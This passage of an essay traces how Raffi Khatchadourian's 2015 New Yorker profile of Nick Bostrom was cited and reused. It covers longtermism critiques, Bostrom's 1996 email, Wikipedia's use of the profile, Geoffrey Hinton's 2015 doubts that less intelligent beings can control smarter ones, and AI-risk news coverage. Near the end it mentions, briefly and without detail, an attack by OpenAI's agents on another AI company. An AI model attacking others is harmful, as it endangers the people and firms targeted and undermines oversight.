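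To explain the doubts about an intelligence explosion, Khatchadourian also wrote, in his own voice, that no programmer had ever created code that could "substantially improve itself". That was reasonable in 2015, but it is less persuasive now that AI models write much of the code at the companies that build their successors. This is not yet I. J. Good's explosion, because engineers still direct and review the work, but it removes an easy reason for dismissing the idea. The sceptics' poor record on dates does not settle whether a self-improving machine would be dangerous.

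### Moral arithmetic and its critics

The article's calculation about future lives fails with "trillions" of digital minds, but it works with the far larger populations that Bostrom's figures allow, which make a minute cut in risk worth 10²⁰ lives. About seven billion people were alive in 2015, so a change in risk too small for anyone ever to detect would be worth more than ten billion times as much as saving all of them. Khatchadourian quotes no philosopher who rejects this. He only adds that Bostrom believes "his work could dwarf the moral importance of anything else", which turns a claim about extinction into one about Bostrom's importance, although the calculation would apply equally to a diplomat who made nuclear war slightly less likely.

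The article already contained two objections, but it used them as colour. One is Bostrom's dialogue between Pascal and a mugger, which Khatchadourian mentions as an example of Bostrom's cleverness. The mugger has forgotten his weapon, so he promises to repay Pascal many times over if Pascal gives him his wallet. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly a lie, but the mugger can always name a reward big enough to outweigh the doubt, so Pascal hands it over. Bostrom was exploring what goes wrong when people multiply tiny probabilities by enormous stakes. The other is Bostrom's question to his colleague Toby Ord about how one person's action can change the total of happiness and suffering if the universe contains infinitely many beings. They left it unresolved, with Ord saying, "My main thinking is that we can sort it out later."

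Moral criticism grew once this kind of reasoning had a name, *longtermism*, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Émile Torres, a former longtermist, argued in 2021 that its logic could justify the suffering and death of millions now for a slightly better chance of a vast future. Crary endorses this warning in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*. She concedes that not all longtermists contemplate extreme measures, but thinks they offer few safeguards against such measures.

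Crary's own objection is more fundamental. She rejects the longtermist assumption that an impartial observer could measure wellbeing and add it up across places, species and centuries. She argues that nobody can recognise an injustice such as racism from that distance, because doing so takes knowledge of the history and institutions that produce it. If she is right, the question of whether an extra happy person makes the world better has no answer, and calculations that depend on it are meaningless. She also objects to ranking a disaster lower because some people would survive it, with climate change as her main example.

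The complaint about climate change matches the article closely. Khatchadourian writes, without attributing the thought to Bostrom, that climate change will probably cause vast damage but "does not seem impossible to survive", and then moves on. In the whiteboard session about famine, the staff ask whether a "merely catastrophic" risk might deserve as much attention as an existential one. Khatchadourian notes that Bostrom organised the problem "with visible pleasure", which may be a quiet moral judgement, but he leaves readers to infer it.

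The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the arithmetic but questions its assumptions. Suppose that humanity runs the same risk of extinction, *r*, in every century, and that each century it survives is worth *v*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, the expected value rises by *fv*, which does not depend on *r*. Even eliminating this century's risk (*f* = 1) is worth only one more century of human life, because the next century is just as dangerous. A high risk therefore does not make reducing it astronomically valuable unless the risk also falls steeply later and stays low.

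Bostrom thinks, however, that a well-designed superintelligence could bring that kind of lasting safety. This is speculative, but he states the assumption openly. A simpler defence counts only people now alive. If the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone were 5 per cent, cutting it to 4 per cent would save an expected 80 million of the world's eight billion people. That is reason enough to work on the problem, provided the 5 per cent estimate is roughly right and the work would reduce the risk. This defence doesn't address Crary's complaint that longtermist philanthropy leaves harmful economic arrangements alone.

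Crary, Torres and Thorstad were not criticizing *The Doomsday Invention* itself. None of the 39 notes to Crary's essay cites Khatchadourian, although one cites Lewis-Kraus's profile of MacAskill. Torres and Thorstad were disputing longtermist scholarship and did not need to discuss a magazine article. Khatchadourian cannot fairly be blamed for missing objections that appeared years later, but some critics were already available. Crary mentions a 2015 *Boston Review* forum in which respondents accused effective altruism of neglecting the political causes of poverty. Khatchadourian names Peter Singer among the philosophers who considered Bostrom's book important. According to Crary, by 2021 Singer doubted that humanity was at a uniquely important moment and wanted to return attention to present suffering.

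### The email of 1996

*The Misfit Prodigy*, Ough's (2025) chapter on Bostrom and his institute, describes how Bostrom published a 1996 email to the Extropians' discussion group, with an apology, on 9 January 2023. Torres had found the email, and Bostrom released it first. In it, Bostrom had given the claim that black people are less intelligent than white people as an example of a blunt statement that he liked and thought true, and had used a racial slur to describe how most people would hear it. He repudiated the email completely, but critics took it and the apology as evidence that a hateful form of eugenics motivated longtermism. Oxford suspended him, then told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere.

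Khatchadourian describes the discussions in the same group as "nerdy, lunatic, imaginative, thought-provoking". The description was appealing in 2015, but a reader who knows about the email will wonder what else people wrote there. A writer in The Point's *Dispatches from the present* found that the email made one doubt "the whole domain of Bostrom-adjacent thoughtspace", but thought it wrong to use such associations as an excuse not to examine one's own beliefs.

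Readers now also expect to hear how Bostrom ran his institute. In 2015, Khatchadourian described Bostrom's diet in detail but wrote almost nothing about what he was like to work for. The colleagues he quotes mostly admire Bostrom or tease him about his blender. Ough reports a resignation letter in which a colleague praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator. Ough also interviewed Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at the institute, who thought a good part of its research was of low quality and described Bostrom's leadership as autocratic.

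## How journalists, reference works and teachers used it from 2016 to 2026

There is good evidence that people cited *The Doomsday Invention* and reused its material, but little evidence of other kinds of influence. Each kind needs its own evidence. A citation shows that somebody used the article, but not how closely they read it. Showing that a later writer reused its facts requires a credit, or a phrase or detail that almost certainly came from the article. Imitation of its form is harder to show because most long profiles resemble one another. A change in how the press covered AI risk is the hardest to show, because that would require counting news stories before and after November 2015 and ruling out other causes.

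### Encyclopaedia entries and a course folder

Wikipedia's article on *Superintelligence* cites Khatchadourian three times. One citation supports the statement that the book was "particularly influential" in raising concerns about existential risk from AI. Another supports a summary of the book's opening fable, in which sparrows go looking for an owl's egg before working out how to tame an owl. The third supports the claim that the philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit "received it as a work of importance".

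The claim about influence is probably true, but Khatchadourian's article is weak support for it. Khatchadourian wrote that Bostrom's book had "struck a nerve" and that Bostrom had become "a philosopher of remarkable influence". But he wrote this sixteen months after the book came out in Britain, too early to know whether the influence would last.

Wikipedia's biography of Bostrom relies on the article more heavily. Its editors cite it for his dislike of school, his final year of study at home and his founding of FHI, and they quote Khatchadourian by name on the book's lack of deep originality. They also introduced a small error by writing that Bostrom researched the relationship between language and reality by studying W. V. Quine. Khatchadourian wrote that Bostrom had studied Quine, a philosopher who explored that relationship.

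Wikipedia's entry on Khatchadourian begins with his reporting on WikiLeaks, the Iraq War, military experiments and genocide, and lists a 2007 article, "Azzam the American", as one of his most notable. This opening does not mention AI. Wikipedia's editors seem to value *The Doomsday Invention* more as a source on Bostrom than as one of Khatchadourian's main achievements.

The only evidence of classroom use is a copy of Khatchadourian's article, printed from the web on 27 April 2020, in the "Readings" folder of CSCI 534, a computer-science course at the University of Southern California. The file doesn't show whether students had to read the article, or whether the teacher wanted them to learn from it or argue with it.

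Bostrom links to the profile from his home page, where he now writes that the birth of superintelligence is "presumably not very far off". In 2015 he told Khatchadourian, more cautiously, that it was "not a ridiculous prospect" to think human-level AI possible within the lifetime of people then alive.

### The forest, the lamps and a phrase about Parfit

The clearest reuse of Khatchadourian's reporting is in Ough's (2025) chapter on Bostrom and FHI in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, a book about people who try to prevent global disasters. Bostrom hosts the chapter on his website. Ough retells the story of the forest clearing, credits *The New Yorker* with describing the teenage Bostrom's experience there as "a euphoric insight into the possibilities of learning and achievement", and names Khatchadourian in an endnote. Ough also borrows Khatchadourian's description of FHI's office as "part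 physics lab, part college dorm room", and says in a footnote that Bostrom's fourteen lamps are "New Yorker-certified".

Ough could have found the forest story elsewhere, because Ross Andersen had already written about the young Bostrom and his anthology in 2013. Ough's credit to Khatchadourian is therefore for the wording. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that the experience was hard to put into words and sent him a photograph of a painting instead of describing it, so the phrase "euphoric insight" is Khatchadourian's own. Ten years later, it was still the standard account.

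Ough also had plenty of his own information. He had visited FHI as a young newspaper reporter in 2015, the year Khatchadourian went, and thought it resembled "the School of Athens taking place in an IT support office". Some details in his account differ from Khatchadourian's, so he didn't copy those from the magazine. Khatchadourian says Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1997, while Ough says 1998 and cites Bostrom's CV. Both writers mention that Bostrom called his vegetable smoothie an "elixir", but Khatchadourian lists nine ingredients and Ough five, with only carrot and cauliflower on both lists.

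Ough borrows one phrase without credit, writing that Parfit "was said to have received the book as a 'work of importance'" without saying who said it. The wording is almost exactly Khatchadourian's own summary, not a quotation from Parfit or Singer. Ough may have taken it from the article or from Wikipedia, which quotes the same phrase and attributes it to *The New Yorker*. Because Ough puts the phrase in quotation marks and doesn't name Singer or the magazine as the source, a reader could easily take it for a direct quotation from Parfit, who died in 2017 and can't be asked about it.

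Other similarities between the article and later coverage do not prove influence. Khatchadourian and Ough both called Bostrom a cartographer, but Bostrom himself describes his work in terms of maps. He told Ough that his 2024 book, *Deep Utopia*, was meant to fill in another part of the map. Khatchadourian also quoted an unnamed "leading researcher" who worried about AI no more than about "overpopulation on Mars". Later accounts attribute a very similar remark from 2015 to Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese technology company Baidu. Those accounts did not need Khatchadourian's article as a source, since it did not name the researcher.

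### Hinton at the Royal Society

Bostrom's conversation with Geoffrey Hinton in London is the passage with the most interesting later history. Earlier that day, an audience member had told Bostrom that people would not be able to contain an advanced AI. Bostrom replied that people tended to fall into two camps, those who thought the problem was hopeless and those who thought it would solve itself, and that both had found a reason to do nothing. Khatchadourian later came upon Bostrom talking with Hinton, the keynote speaker. Hinton was saying that AI would arrive "no sooner than 2070." He also said, "I am in the camp that is hopeless," which sounds like a response to Bostrom's complaint about the two camps.

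The exchange that followed, about governments terrorising people with AI and discovery being "too sweet", had interested Bill Benzon in 2015. Hinton also said agencies such as the N.S.A. were already trying to abuse similar technology, and that he could have defended his research with "the usual arguments". Khatchadourian added a comparison with Oppenheimer, who had said that scientists go ahead with anything "technically sweet" and argue afterwards about what to do with it.

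Over refreshments, Khatchadourian asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control his parents. He said a baby can control its mother because of "biological hardwiring", but that there was otherwise no "good track record of less intelligent things controlling things of greater intelligence".

In May 2023, Cade Metz reported in *The New York Times* that Hinton had left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. According to Metz, when people asked Hinton how he could work on something so dangerous, he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark about what is technically sweet, but he no longer did. Hinton also said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't, the kind of argument he had dismissed in 2015.

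Khatchadourian made the comparison in his own voice in 2015, and in 2023 Metz reported it as something Hinton used to say. Metz might have taken it from the magazine, but I think the simpler explanation is that Hinton had Oppenheimer in mind all along.

 

Khatchadourian noticed that Hinton smiled awkwardly as he said "sweet", perhaps because he had just likened himself to the inventor of the bomb. Hinton may also have read the article and adopted the fuller quotation from it. Metz didn't need the article to learn any of this, because he was interviewing Hinton himself and had already written *Genius Makers*, a book about the researchers behind deep learning. The idea for that book didn't come from Khatchadourian either, since Metz decided to write it in 2016 after watching an AI at work, according to *Idealists, Big Tech, and AI* (Hackford, 2021), an account of a Computer History Museum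 event.

Hinton's forecast is more valuable than the Oppenheimer line because Khatchadourian recorded it in 2015, when Hinton held that view. In 2023 Hinton described his former views from memory, and not always in the same way. He told CBS in March that he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, and told Metz that he had thought it was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". In 2015 his earliest date was 2070, 55 years away. By March 2023 he expected it in 20 years or less, by 2043 at the latest. In under eight years, his forecast had moved at least 27 years earlier.

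The conversation also suggests that Hinton's concerns predate 2023, the year he is commonly said to have suddenly become worried. Wikipedia's biography of him begins its account of his concerns in that year. In 2015 he had told Khatchadourian that less intelligent things seldom control more intelligent ones, which is close to the centre of Bostrom's argument. By 2023 his view of the timing had changed far more than his view of the danger. He had also left the hopeless camp, at least in practice. In August 2024 he co-signed a letter supporting a Californian bill that would have required companies training the most expensive models to assess their risks, and that December he said that only government regulation could force large companies to do more safety research.

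Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI includes Hinton's 2015 remarks, citing Khatchadourian and an article in *Slate*, but combines them misleadingly. It says Hinton noted the poor record of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones, "but said he continued his research" because discovery was too sweet. In fact, Hinton first gave the sweetness of discovery as his reason for continuing despite what governments might do with AI. He spoke about control only afterwards, in answer to a different question from a different person. Wikipedia's version makes it seem that he was knowingly risking the creation of something nobody could control. In Khatchadourian's article, he admits to helping build a tool for oppressive governments, but expects the uncontrollable machine to be at least half a century away.

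### Later profiles

Tim Adams interviewed Bostrom for *The Observer* in June 2016, seven months after Khatchadourian's article. The headline was Bostrom's line "We are like small children playing with a bomb", which Khatchadourian had quoted in his second paragraph. Adams could have found the line in its original source, *Superintelligence*, while preparing for the interview, so the shared quotation doesn't show that he drew on Khatchadourian's article.

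*The New Yorker* returned to the subject several times. In his November 2023 profile of Hinton, Joshua Rothman explains a technical field through one man's life, as Khatchadourian had done with Bostrom. Rothman writes about the deaths of Hinton's two wives from cancer, and about the old quarrel between researchers who wanted to program rules into machines and those, like Hinton, who wanted networks to learn from data. He also explains Hinton's idea of "mortal computation", in which what a machine has learned cannot be transferred and dies with its hardware. Andrew Marantz's 2024 article on AI-safety circles follows a group rather than a single thinker, including Katja Grace, who had helped to start the research project AI Impacts while at Bostrom's institute.

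This way of writing predates "The Doomsday Invention." *The New Yorker* profiled the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in 1981, and Khatchadourian had already used the same method to write about Julian Assange. Rothman and Marantz could have learned it from many of the magazine's writers. Their choice of subjects seems to reflect a change in the field more than Khatchadourian's influence. In 2015, a reporter writing about the danger of AI went to a philosopher and gave the leading engineer a page near the end, but by 2023 the engineer was worried enough about AI to be the main subject.

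Of these later writers, only Ough, who was writing a book, definitely credits Khatchadourian. The others could have drawn on *The Doomsday Invention* without saying so, since newspapers and magazines seldom acknowledge earlier articles and print no endnotes.

### News coverage of AI risk

Eric Horvitz, who convened the 2009 Asilomar meeting, and Ethan Fast studied thirty years of *New York Times* articles in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They found that discussion of AI had increased sharply since 2009 and had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, although worries about losing control of AI had grown in recent years. The study covers one newspaper and cannot isolate the effect of one magazine article, but the increase in discussion began six years before Khatchadourian published his article, so he was joining a trend already under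 way.

Other people had also given editors reasons to cover the subject. In 2014, Stephen Hawking complained in an editorial that humanity was treating AI as if aliens had announced their arrival and we had replied that we would leave the lights on. Elon Musk made headlines that August by calling AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The open letter of January 2015 brought the first large burst of news stories, ten months before the article. Some influential people also knew Bostrom's work before *The New Yorker* covered it. As Ough recounts, Sam Altman, later the head of OpenAI, wrote in February 2015 that *Superintelligence* was "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk, and Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee that October.

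The much larger burst of 2023 had obvious causes that did not depend on the 2015 article. ChatGPT had come out the previous November. In March, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking laboratories to pause the training of more powerful systems for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people signed it. Hinton left Google on 1 May. On 30 May, hundreds of experts and public figures, including more than a hundred professors of AI, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Journalists had a new event to report every few weeks.

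Journalists' vocabulary also came from sources other than Khatchadourian's article. In 2023 they took up "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The term seems to have originated in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, the forum that Khatchadourian had not named.

Opinion polls suggest that a single 12,400-word article in a weekly magazine is unlikely to have measurably changed public fear of AI, though polls are no substitute for counts of news stories. In May 2023, Reuters/Ipsos found that 61 per cent of American adults feared AI could threaten civilisation. A *Politico* poll in September 2026 put the figure at 63 per cent, only two points higher after three years of constant coverage. In the final months, that coverage included an attack by OpenAI's own agents on another AI company and a prominent researcher's resignation from Anthropic.

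The article could still have had a slower effect, by persuading editors that a subject they associated with science fiction deserved a serious reporter and several months of work. No editor or reporter is known to have said that it did. When Oxford closed Bostrom's institute in April 2024, *The Guardian* used the headline "Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher", which Ough quotes with some irritation. The headline identified Bostrom by his link to Musk rather than by his work on superintelligence.
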